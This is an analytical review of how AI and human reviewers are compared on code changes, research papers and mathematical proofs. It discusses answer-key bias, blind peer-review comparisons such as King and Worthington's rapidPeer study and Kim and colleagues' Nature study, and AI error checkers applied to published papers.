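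Answer keys can also go out of date. In a change to Microsoft's Azure software, the human reviewer confirmed that Java 21 was the current long-term-support version, while Codex and Claude Code both said it was Java 25. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* treats the AI reviewers' answer as a fabrication. But Java 25 was released as a long-term-support version in September 2025, so their answer may have been wrong when the change was made but correct by the time they ran.

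### Research papers and the severity of concerns

*Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) reports much higher recall, based on 20 of Wu's own submissions to computer architecture conferences and the reviews they had received. Ten AI reviewers, all running on Anthropic's Opus 4.7 but with different specialities and reviewing styles, together wrote an average of 94 comments per paper. On average, they recovered 85% of the concerns that a paper's human reviewers had raised.

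The AI reviewers recovered 96% of the major concerns (139 of 145), 86% of the moderate ones and 41% of the minor ones. If recall really does rise with severity, an overall recall figure understates how useful an AI review is to an author, because the concerns it misses tend to be less serious.

One reason for caution is that Opus 4.7 also did the matching. It scored how similar each human comment was to each AI comment on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.65 was a full match and a score from 0.35 up to 0.65 was a partial match, but both counted as recovered. The median score among the 576 recovered concerns was 0.65, so nearly half may have been only partial matches. Counting only full matches could reduce the pooled recall from 84% to as little as about 42%. An AI call also assigned the severity labels from the text of the human reviews, so the labels aren't quite the reviewers'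 own.

Recall also depends on the number of comments. With four AI reviewers instead of ten, the number of comments fell from 94 to 38 and recall fell from 85% to 72%. Major concerns such as "the evaluation is too weak" probably apply to many papers, so a long list of comments will match some of them by chance. A simple check would be to match each paper's AI comments against the human reviews of a different paper. The resulting recall would roughly equal the part of the original recall that comes from generic criticism.

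About 29 AI comments per paper matched nothing in the human reviews. Wu counts these as false alarms, which gives a precision of about two thirds, but says some may be valid concerns that no reviewer wrote down. That possibility affects every test in this section.

### Why the AI can't win

Suppose a code change has ten real defects. A human reviewer found four of them and made no mistaken comments. An AI reviewer makes eight comments. Two are about defects the human found, five are about other real defects, and one is wrong.

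| | Key: the human's four findings | Key: all ten defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human recall | 100% | 40% |
| AI recall | 50% | 70% |
| Human precision | 100% | 100% |
| AI precision | 25% | 88% |

The AI found nearly twice as many defects as the human, but its recall is half the human's when the human's findings are the answer key. Its five new findings add nothing to its recall, and they lower its precision because they count as false alarms. Even if the AI found all ten defects, its recall would only equal the human's.

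So a test of this kind can show that AI reviewers miss issues people caught, but it can't show that they catch more than people do. A perfect score plus one confirmed extra finding would put the AI ahead, but the confirmation would have to come from outside the key. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) tested eight leading models on 350 pull requests. When the models saw only the changed lines, they detected 15% to 31% of the issues people had flagged. Kumar concludes that AI code review "remains far below human expert performance". This doesn't follow, because the human reviews supplied the answer key and were never scored themselves. *AACR-Bench* (2026), another code review benchmark, similarly argues that keys taken from raw pull request comments are noisy and incomplete.

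Many of the AI findings that these tests don't count are probably useful. Zhang and colleagues inspected 92 of the AI comments on six pull requests and judged 77 of them (84%) useful. If that rate held for all 3,528 comments, the four tools made nearly 3,000 useful ones, compared with 234 human concerns in the answer key. The number of distinct failures found would be far lower, because many comments would be duplicates and "useful" also includes suggestions for improvement. Six pull requests is also a tiny sample.

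The choice of answer key affects the result, as the data on instruction files show. Missing content accounted for 24.6% of human comments and 5.4% of AI comments, while formatting and structure accounted for 2.8% of human comments and 19.0% of AI comments. A key built from the human comments has 648 entries about missing content and 76 about formatting. A key built from the AI comments would have many more entries about formatting, and human reviewers would score badly on it.

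These tests are still useful because they measure how much of what people catch the AI also catches, which a team needs to know before it drops its human reviewers. In c-CRAB, all four tools together left 137 of the 234 human concerns unresolved, so a team relying on them alone would have missed those concerns. A human-written answer key is also the right one when the aim is to enforce a team's own standards. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI agents, built a benchmark for this purpose from the comments of reviewers it trusted (Hollon, 2026, *Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench*).

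### When AI findings go into the key

The bias can also favor the AI. In the ten-defect example, an answer key made from the AI's seven correct findings would give the AI 100% recall and the human 29%.

GitHub has a separate benchmark also called ReviewBench. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes its key as "multi-source ground truth", so it doesn't depend on a single set of reviewers. This is an improvement on human comments alone, but the scores then depend on how much each source contributed. Suppose a key has 100 bugs, some from people and the rest from an AI tool, and each side can find 30% of the other's bugs. If each contributed 50, both score 65%. If the AI tool contributed 70, it scores 79% and the people score 51%, although neither has become better or worse at finding bugs. Anyone comparing AI with people on a mixed key needs to know those shares.

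GitHub also sells an AI reviewer, Copilot, and used ReviewBench to develop it. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs in the benchmark's 219 proposed changes, at a budget of $3 per review. The best single-model set-up caught 61.3%. These figures can help readers choose between AI reviewers, but they don't include a human score.

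An AI-written key probably favours AI less than a human-written key favours people. A human-written key gives human reviewers full marks for their past reviews, whereas an AI reviewer tested against an AI-written key usually has to find the bugs again, and Pogorelec notes that separate runs of the same model can find different ones. An AI-written key can also favour AI more subtly, because it omits any type of bug that no AI tool notices, so the next AI tool loses no marks for missing it.

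Companies that sell AI reviewers also have an incentive to choose a favourable key. DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* reports that the tool Greptile had 82% recall in its maker's test and 45% when a competitor, Augment Code, tested it on the same five repositories. Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks* says that Augment added missing issues to an existing key and that its own product then came first. DeepSource and Qodo also sell AI reviewers. Adding missing issues is right, but a company will tend to add the ones its own tool can find.

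### What a fair key would need

A fair key needs findings from both sides and judges who don't know where each one came from. In practice, that might look like this:

1. People and AI systems review the same work separately, with the same materials and a stated amount of time.
2. Researchers pool the findings, remove the names and rewrite them in one style, since AI comments are often easy to recognise.
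3. Judges decide whether each finding is real and how serious it is, then merge the duplicates.
4. Researchers score everyone against the merged list, and add to it when a later reviewer finds something new.

In the ten-defect example, the pooled key has nine entries. The human's recall is 44% and the AI's is 78%, close to the true values of 40% and 70%. Both estimates are slightly too high because neither reviewer found the tenth defect.

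A method ecologists use to count fish can also estimate the total number of defects, including those both reviewers missed. Ecologists mark the fish in one catch and see how many turn up in a second. For defects, the estimate is the product of the two reviewers' totals divided by the number of defects both found. In this example it is 4 × 7 / 2 = 14, when there are ten. The method assumes that the AI is as likely to find a defect the human found as one the human missed. If people and AI look for different things, as they seem to with instruction files, they find few of the same defects and the estimate is too high. Planting a few errors in the work would provide a separate check.

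Much of the material for a pooled key already exists. The coders in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* sorted comments without seeing who had written them, and checked the human concerns against the author's later edits, the replies and the facts. Their collection includes roughly 1,170 AI comments that raised a definite concern but were left out of the key. Checking those the same way would be a good start. Researchers would have to treat the author's edits with caution, though, since authors may act on a maintainer's comment simply because the maintainer decides whether to merge their work.

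## Blind comparisons of AI and human peer reviews

Researchers can also compare AI and human reviewers without an answer key. They have an AI review the same version of a manuscript that a person reviewed, remove the names from both reviews, and ask judges which is better. The AI can be rated above the human this way, which can't happen when the human's comments are the answer key. But because nobody lists the manuscript's errors, a preference for the AI's review doesn't by itself show that the AI found more of them.

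### Claude against well-paid reviewers

In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) tried to give human reviewers the best possible conditions. Their manuscripts came from rapidPeer, a service of Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, which King directs. University faculty use it to get comments on a draft before submitting it to a journal. Experts in the field choose a reviewer from another institution. RapidPeer pays that reviewer well, hides the authors' identity and asks for at least a page and a half to two pages of constructive suggestions.

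These reviews seem unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated theirs as high or very high quality, and former journal editors told King and Worthington that the reviews were among the best they had seen.

The study used every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, which gave 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews, because ten manuscripts had two. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In the *matched* condition, it had the anonymised manuscript, the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools. In the *tuned* condition, it had a prompt designed for the model and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. King and Worthington wrote that prompt before any judging and never adjusted it in response to the judges' scores.

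The main judge was GPT-5.5, which comes from a different company, OpenAI. It worked as follows:

1. It looked at the manuscript and decided which of seven areas applied: theory and idea, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. A paper without figures got no judgement on figures.
2. It ranked the two reviews overall, without the manuscript in front of it.
3. It ranked them again within each area that applied, and rated each review from 0 to 10.
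4. It made every comparison in both orders, and a review won only if it came out ahead both times.

The AI review won in 132 of the 134 pairs. In the other two, GPT-5.5 changed its choice when the order changed. The AI reviews also came out ahead in all seven areas. *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that one of the paper's own figures appears to show 134 wins, but the difference is too small to matter.

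Three former editors of leading journals then each compared ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews, without knowing which review was the AI's. They clearly preferred the AI reviews, picking them in 26 of 30 judgements (87%). A result this low would be very unlikely if the editors' true rate were 99%, as GPT-5.5's was, so GPT-5.5 probably favours AI reviews somewhat more than the editors do.

King and Worthington also audited the claims in the human reviews and the matched AI reviews, counting a claim as incorrect if the manuscript contained evidence against it. EconoTimes reports that 57 of 1,039 assessments of AI claims (5.5%) found the claim incorrect, compared with 152 of 956 for human claims (15.9%). Claims that nobody could verify stayed in the totals but didn't count as errors. The error rate is the study's nearest equivalent to a false-alarm rate, and Claude did better on it than the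 human reviewers, whereas CriticGPT had done worse. The AI reviews cited no invented sources.

### What the authors checked, and what they left out

AI models can prefer text that other AI models wrote, so King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. Longer reviews may look more thorough, so they also compared only reviews of similar length. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI kept its lead in both checks. In another check, GPT-5.5 had the full manuscript when it made the overall comparison. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the AI review still won at least 132 of the 134 pairs, and that the human review never won in both orders.

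The study didn't measure whether authors' revisions improved their papers, test decisions about what to publish, or measure how switching journals to AI reviews would affect science. King and Worthington also say that extending the result beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences would take more evidence. They disclose their role in creating and running rapidPeer, and fairly note that the findings don't favour it, since its own reviewers did worse than the AI in the comparison.

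*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects objections that other researchers raised on social media. One is that nearly all the papers were quantitative. King and Worthington say the collection includes purely qualitative studies, but both can be true if there were only a few. Another objection is that an AI drew up the areas on which the AI judge compared the reviews. This objection is stronger against the seven separate rankings than against the overall ranking, where the editors mostly agreed with GPT-5.5.

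A more serious objection is that the editors apparently weren't specialists in the papers' topics and, according to EconoTimes, hadn't read the manuscripts. They could tell whether a review looked careful, specific and constructive, but had little way of knowing whether its criticisms were right. Erz doesn't doubt that AI models review papers well, and typically runs one on a draft before showing it to colleagues.

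### Scientists rating one criticism at a time

Kim and colleagues split the human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into 2,960 separate criticisms. Scientists in each paper's subfield then spent 469 hours rating them. They first judged whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it was at least marginally significant, they also judged whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for it.

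The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The last column below is the share of criticisms that were correct, had the top score for significance and came with enough evidence.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
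| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

The top-rated human reviewer was right more often than any of the AI reviewers. GPT-5.2 had a higher combined score mainly because its correct criticisms were rated more significant, but raters agreed least about significance. When a second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms, the two raters gave the same answer on correctness 86% of the time but on significance only 60%. The other two AI reviewers' leads over the top-rated human were small enough to be due to chance.

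This study probably wasn't blind. After each paper, the scientists answered a survey about which AI reviewers matched the best human reviewer, so they presumably knew which reviews came from AI. The AI criticisms also had a distinctive layout, with a claim followed by quotations and comments. Knowing which reviews came from AI could have biased the ratings for or against them.

Of the raters' 260 comments on the AI reviewers' weaknesses, 54 were about ignorance of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for omitting details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The expert replied that teams at CERN, the European physics laboratory, keep those details internally and that nobody expects authors to publish them. Another 37 were about the AI claiming something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a study of air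 pollution in China hadn't corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper describes the correction and gives the equation.

Twenty-eight comments praised the AI reviewers for reading the authors' code, which occasionally turned up bugs or mismatches with the text. One expert was impressed and admitted to not regularly reading code because it takes too long.

### How much the reviewers overlap

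Kim and colleagues also measured how often one reviewer made the same criticism as another. On average, a single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of a human reviewer's criticisms, and a second human reviewer raised 25.8%. (GPT-5.4 did the matching, with a correction for its error rate on pairs that people had labelled.)

The second figure is the human baseline that the tests on instruction files lacked. By that standard, an AI that recovers a quarter of a referee's points does about as well as another referee, though the 25.8% is for papers in the natural sciences and doesn't directly apply to code or instruction files.

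About 26% of the AI criticisms did not appear in any human review of the paper. The experts rated 82% of these correct, but these criticisms were less often highly significant than those that human reviewers also raised.

AI reviewers make the same criticisms as one another much more often than human reviewers do. Kim and colleagues paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. Two AI reviewers made the same point in 21% of pairs, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers.

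That seven-to-one ratio overstates the difference because the AI reviews were shorter, averaging about four points compared with about nine in the human reviews. Two identical four-point reviews produce 16 pairs of points, of which four match, or 25%. Two identical nine-point reviews produce 81 pairs, of which nine match, or 11%. The AI reviewers' 21% is therefore over four fifths of what identical reviews would score, while the humans' 3% is under a third. On this rough calculation, the real ratio is closer to three to one. Adding a second and third AI reviewer still brings much less than adding a second and third person. Together, the three AI reviewers made only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms, though they commented on the parts of the paper behind 83% of them.

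### Why the two studies disagree

King and Worthington's AI reviewer beat human reviewers in almost every blind comparison. In the *Nature* study, the scientists also compared whole reviews, and judged GPT-5.2's at least as good as the top-rated human's on 48.6% of papers. The other two models' reviews met that standard on a little under a third of papers.

Different human baselines explain part of the gap. The top-rated human was the best of up to three referees, chosen by the judge afterwards, while most rapidPeer papers had a single reviewer. GPT-5.2 did at least as well as the lowest-rated referee on 73.4% of papers. For a referee picked at random, the figure would presumably be between 48.6% and 73.4%, still far below 99%.

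The result also depends on whether judges rate individual criticisms or whole reviews. Scientists rated GPT-5.2's individual criticisms above those of the top-rated human, but thought its whole review was worse on just over half the papers. Kim and colleagues had told the AI reviewers to make no more than five criticisms, with the most significant first, while the human referees had no limit. A review that short can have a high average rating per criticism and still leave out a lot. Claude did not have this disadvantage at rapidPeer, where the guidelines ask reviewers to be comprehensive.

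The two studies also judged criticisms differently. Kim and colleagues used scientists from the right subfield, who could recognise a criticism that no specialist would make. King and Worthington's audit marked a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it. That audit would have caught the complaint about the missing climate correction, but probably not the one about the CERN data, because those details are missing from the paper. This may be one reason the AI was more accurate than the humans in one study and less accurate than the best human in the other.

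Claude Opus 4.8 is also newer than any of the models in the *Nature* study and may be a better reviewer. But newer models haven't consistently scored higher on PeerReview Bench, an automated benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from their ratings. The benchmark combines precision with recall of the humans' best criticisms. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.9 out of 100, and the later Opus 4.7 scored 50.5. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2 because it made fewer criticisms. The choice of judges and the limit of five criticisms probably account for more of the disagreement than the newer model does. Having subfield experts rate the rapidPeer pairs with the manuscripts in hand would help resolve the disagreement.

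### Three medical comparisons and a conference

King and Worthington mention two other comparisons from 2026, both at medical journals, with opposite results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated those from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

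These results may conflict less than they seem to. The *BMJ Open* study looked at which points the reviews made, while in the cardiology study, editors rated the reviews' quality. Editors could rate an AI review higher even if its points were less varied.

The *BMJ* is running a larger comparison. *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions* (Alahdab, Franco and colleagues) describes a pilot in which an editor rated 25 AI reviews and 10 human reviews of five submissions, using a standard questionnaire with a five-point scale. The AI reviews averaged 4.12 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, against 2.70 for the human reviews, and 3.72 against 1.80 for comments on writing, organisation, tables and figures. Five papers and one rater are too few to rely on, and the models are from 2024 and 2025. The full study will cover 200 submissions to four journals and add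 a second editor and a survey of authors.

The largest use of AI reviews so far was at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26). *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the conference had nearly 29,000 submissions, about double the year before, and a programme committee of 28,000 people. The organisers gave each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review one AI review in addition to its human reviews. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a paper about AI review in finance and accounting, reports that authors and committee members rated the AI reviews better than the human ones at identifying technical errors.

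That rating comes closer than the others to measuring who catches more failures, and authors are well placed to know whether an alleged error in their own paper is real. But it records an impression of how well the reviews found errors, and nobody counted the errors. It wasn't blind either, because the organisers clearly labelled the AI reviews.

Comparisons like these will get harder as human reviewers use more AI. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* also reports that an AI detector classified about 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, another AI conference, as fully AI-generated. A study that used those reviews as its human baseline would partly compare AI with AI. King and Worthington believe people wrote all the reviews in their human baseline, since many date from before ChatGPT and neither the style nor the quality changed over time.

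### Whether the preferred review catches more errors

Suppose a paper's main result depends on a mistake in one table. One reviewer writes half a page explaining why the table can't be right. Another writes three pages of sensible advice on the framing, missing citations and extra analyses. The second review is better on most of King and Worthington's seven areas, and a judge who hasn't read the paper would probably choose it, even though it misses the one failure that matters.

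King and Worthington's checks partly answer this objection. The audit of claims shows that Claude's reviews weren't fluent nonsense. When GPT-5.5 had the manuscript, it could also have confirmed the first reviewer's complaint about the table, since checking an alleged mistake is easier than finding one. But it couldn't penalise a review for missing a mistake that neither reviewer mentioned and that it didn't detect. Models from different companies can miss the same mistakes, so using OpenAI's model to judge Anthropic's doesn't fully solve the problem.

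An AI judge may also have the same weaknesses as an AI reviewer. The computer scientist James Zou says in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) that AI is strongest on checkable inconsistencies and weaker on a paper's novelty or significance. Yet GPT-5.5 preferred Claude's reviews on everything, including theory and idea. Claude may have improved since Zou spoke in March, or GPT-5.5 may not be good at telling who is right about novelty. The editors might have been able to tell which explanation was right if they had known the fields and read the papers.

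The instructions to the human reviewers also matter. RapidPeer asks for constructive suggestions, and King and Worthington contrast its reviewers with journal referees who look for a fatal flaw on page 3 so that they can stop reading. A reviewer who looks for fatal flaws may be more likely to find one. In the *Less is More* experiment, a single instruction greatly changed what people found. The rapidPeer reviews may therefore show human reviewers at their best at giving advice, but not at catching errors. Claude worked under the same guidelines in the matched condition, so its recall might also rise with different ones.

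An AI review could also be preferred to a human review of the same length because it is clearer, more specific and better supported, even if it identifies no more problems. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) finds that AI reviews contain more of the concerns that human reviewers raised than a single human review does, but that this lead largely disappears after controlling for length. King and Worthington's AI reviews, however, kept their lead in preference at similar lengths.

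In the *Nature* study, GPT-5.2's criticisms were better on average, but the top-rated human reviewers made about twice as many good ones. Across all the ratings, 544 criticisms from the top-rated humans passed all three tests, compared with 259 from GPT-5.2. These counts are a rough guide because some papers had two raters, so some criticisms on both sides count twice.

Much of that shortfall comes from the limit of five criticisms, which Kim and colleagues describe as a stricter standard for the AI. When they raised GPT-5.4's limit from five to 15 in a later test on PeerReview Bench, it made about twice as many criticisms, and its recall of the humans' best ones rose from 27% to 42%. Its precision, as scored by an AI judge, stayed at around 95%, so the extra criticisms were apparently as good as the first few.

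## Errors found in published research papers

A more direct way to test whether AI finds real errors is to run it on published papers and have people check each mistake it reports. This measures precision well but can't show that AI beats referees, because published papers no longer contain the errors that referees got fixed.

### How an error checker works

lennxa, in *AI Checks Papers for Errors*, quotes *Nature*'s description of two early projects, Black Spatula and YesNoError. Both extract the text, tables and images from a paper, then tell a model what it is looking at and what kinds of error to hunt for. They may run the model several times, at a cost of 15 cents to a few dollars per paper.

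*To Err Is Human* describes a more elaborate version, the AI Correctness Checker:

1. Software converts the PDF into text and formulas.
2. GPT-5 lists objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, invalid proof steps, and tables that contradict the text. Its instructions are to ignore novelty, writing quality and choices of experimental design.
3. A second GPT-5 call rechecks each mistake, drops the false alarms and labels the mistakes that look substantive.
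4. Further calls sort the mistakes by type and suggest fixes.
5. In the validation study, people confirmed or rejected each one.

Searching a paper repeatedly without rechecking the findings leaves people with many possible problems to sort through. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that, on each run, lists ten possible problems and has a 10% chance of finding a critical one. After ten runs, someone would have to read about 100 items to find one critical error.

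*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a separate recheck can help AI reviewers catch more errors. OSVerify, an open-source proof checker, uses one AI agent to propose errors and another to judge each one. In one test, it used a fairly weak model to review 200 solutions to hard problems, 163 of them wrong, and rejected at most 5% of the correct solutions. It caught 84.7% of the wrong solutions, compared with 54.4% for a single call to the same model and 69.2% for a vote among 16 calls. Voting helps less than the number of votes suggests because models tend to miss the same errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges that was worth only about two independent votes.

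### Mistakes in 2,500 AI papers

*To Err Is Human* ran its checker on 2,500 randomly chosen papers from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and a journal, TMLR. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. About 54% of the flagged mistakes were in mathematics or formulas.

| Venue | Flags per paper, earliest years | Flags per paper, 2025 | Papers with a possible substantive mistake |
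| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 | 30.8% |
| ICLR | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 | 23.8% |
| TMLR | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 | 36.0% |

Longer appendices could explain a rise like this, but NeurIPS papers showed one even when the checker read only their first ten pages.

These figures count flags, not confirmed mistakes. To measure precision, the researchers checked all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They were judging their own tool and drew the 60 papers from those with at least one flag marked substantive, so precision on ordinary papers could differ.

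To measure recall, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60.0% of them, ranging from 66.7% for mathematics and formulas to 53.8% for cross-references. If both rates hold for the full sample, the average paper has about 6.5 real mistakes (4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60). This estimate is rough because the recall figure comes from planted mistakes.

### Slips and errors that matter

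Each of the 263 confirmed mistakes counts once, regardless of severity. One is in a robotics paper, where the text gives 500 optimisation steps and a table gives 1,000. Another is in an optimal control paper, where a derivation relies on a ratio of two probability distributions that doesn't exist. That error invalidates three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

The human checkers called 86 of the 263 mistakes (33%) substantive. They considered the other 177 to be slips, such as wrong cross-references and typos that don't affect the main results. The AI called 76 mistakes substantive, and it agreed with the human checkers on 62 of them.

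The share of mistakes that change a conclusion is probably well below a third, because "substantive" also covers anything that could confuse a typical reader in a non-obvious way. For example, one paper said a dataset had 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million. Both the AI and the human checker called this mistake substantive, although it doesn't necessarily change any result.

The way the researchers chose the 60 papers also raises the share of mistakes that are substantive. About 27% of papers in the full sample had a flag marked substantive. If those papers averaged 1.3 genuine substantive mistakes each, as the 60 did, then about 9% of all the genuine mistakes the checker found were substantive by its own label. The figure might be nearer a fifth by human standards, because people also judged 24 of the 187 mistakes that the AI called minor to be substantive.

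The share of serious errors is lower under a stricter definition. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open AI models, introduces MathErrataBench, a test with 717 known issues in 200 mathematics preprints. Most come from authors' corrections in later versions. Only 47 (6.6%) are serious, meaning that a full repair would require an essentially new proof or a major loss of content, or that no repair is known.

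For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into a form that a computer can check, then had AI models look for discrepancies. In seven papers, the models found a missing assumption that made the theorem false as printed. Most of these assumptions were trivial ones that an expert reader would fill in without noticing.

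The number of confirmed mistakes is a poor measure of how much a checker helps science, because a wrong cross-reference only wastes a few minutes of a reader's time, while a broken main theorem can mislead everyone who builds on it. Minor mistakes are still worth fixing when a check costs under $0.50 a paper, particularly since the checker can often suggest the fix. In one set of 240 confirmed mistakes, it suggested a correct fix for 157.

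### Errors that led to corrections and retractions

One way to test whether reviewers catch errors that matter is to use papers that have already been corrected or retracted. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) does this with SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers from ten fields. The papers contain 91 errors that their authors acknowledged; 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions.

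The first results were poor. OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten models, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Precision here counts every flag outside the answer key as false, but experts who examined two papers in case studies found only one genuine error missing from the key. On a withdrawn geometry paper, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro criticised only the one section that the error didn't affect.

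A year later, Jayaram and colleagues tested Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations or proofs from mathematics and computer science. PAT divides a paper into segments and spends more computing time on the hardest ones. Another agent then combines the findings and checks for invented references. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the 29 errors (55.2%), while PAT, running on the same model, found 26 (89.7%).

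Much of the increase from 21.1% may come from changes to the test. The newer test left out duplicated figures, on which o3 scored zero, and accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. Even under the old grading, o3 found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors when given four tries. The retraction notices may also have been in the newer models' training data. The gap between PAT and the single call is more informative, because both were tested on the same errors with the same grader. But Jayaram and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for this test.

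MathErrataBench is larger and newer, though it covers preprints. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the known issues, including 45 of the 47 serious ones. It also reported about 15 issues per paper, compared with 2 to 7 for the other models, and the scoring doesn't penalise extra reports. Astra found every known issue in only 46% of the papers, and 72 issues were missed by all 11 models. No human referees took either test, so neither can show whether AI reviewers have overtaken human ones.

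### Errors that authors acknowledged in 2026

The strongest confirmation of an error is when authors admit it and fix it. Google offered PAT to authors submitting to STOC, a theory conference, and ICML, a machine-learning conference. Of the 124 STOC authors who answered a survey, 11.6% said PAT had found a significant theoretical error that took over an hour to fix. Of the 733 ICML authors who answered, 35.4% said the same. The computer scientist Vijay Vazirani wrote that PAT had found "a subtle though fatal bug in my algorithm" and that there was still time to fix it. Another team had to change or add seven to eight pages. The survey covers a minority of the more than 4,700 submissions that went through PAT, and authors whom PAT helped may have been more likely to reply.

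OSVerify has found serious errors that other checks missed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints from OpenAI. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision. OSVerify also found an error in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks by other AI systems had found nothing. In another AI-assisted manuscript, which three other AI reviews had passed, OSVerify caught an error that invalidated the proof.

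Some of the errors AI has found are in work that people have relied on for years. The new preface to the published textbook *Representations of p-adic reductive groups* (2026) credits Claude with helping to correct mathematical errors. The author also replaced a proof, now described as "completely wrong", with one written by Gemini.

A case in economics is less clear. QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) reports that a system from Axiom Math flagged an assumption that Robert Aumann had stated but not proved in a famous 1976 theorem. When the Harvard economist Scott Kominers asked colleagues about it, they first said that it made sense and that Aumann knew. The unproved step is a gap in the proof, but it doesn't make the theorem false.

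*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) lists a case involving a test set rather than a paper. An AI-assisted review of FrontierMath, a set of 350 hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After a human review, Epoch AI revised 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set, so the AI's first estimate was not too high in this case.

In these cases, most of the errors that invalidated an argument were in drafts, and the authors could usually fix them. The cases are better evidence that AI can improve papers before publication than that many published conclusions are wrong.

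### Why algebra is easier to check than data

A reader can find an algebra mistake using only the page it is on, a mismatch between two numbers by comparing them, and an invented citation with one search. The company GPTZero scanned NeurIPS papers, flagged references that had no match or only a partial match, and had a person verify every flag (Fortune, 2026).

A flawed design is harder to see because the paper may accurately describe everything the researchers did. The reviewer has to know what they should have done instead. The seven deleted passages that no system noticed in Litvak's psychology papers posed a similar problem, because the reviewer had to know what was missing. Overstated claims in prose are also difficult to find. On MathErrataBench, the average model found 53% of broken proof steps but only 35% of the claims that went further than the mathematics supported.

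Rerunning a paper's calculations can reveal problems that reading can't. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026), an AI agent tried to reproduce calculations from 111 physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly 42% of them. Of its 88 criticisms, 85 came up only after it had run a calculation. The papers' authors have not confirmed these concerns as errors. The agent was also asked to reproduce the papers, not to criticise them, so an agent told to look for faults might find more by reading.

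Fabricated data can be even harder to detect, since a careful forger makes the numbers agree. Evidence of fraud often lies outside the paper, for example in an image that also appears in another article. SPOT excludes errors of that kind, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a reviewer can catch fraud. An honest, internally consistent paper can also be wrong. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that large replication projects reproduced only 36% of the psychology results they tested, and checking the algebra would not identify most of the results that failed.

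### False accusations and unvetted tools

Many false alarms come from misreading the file. In *To Err Is Human*, the conversion software dropped a square root, and the checker reported the formula as wrong. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an alleged error in one of the proofs that arose because PDF extraction had lost a bar over a symbol. Someone resolved it by consulting the typeset source.

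Better software can fix such problems, but models also misunderstand correct arguments. Among the most common complaints about PAT was that it called correct proofs wrong, and only 55.8% of the STOC respondents said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) warns that an auditor's mistakes can make a paper's sound results look wrong.

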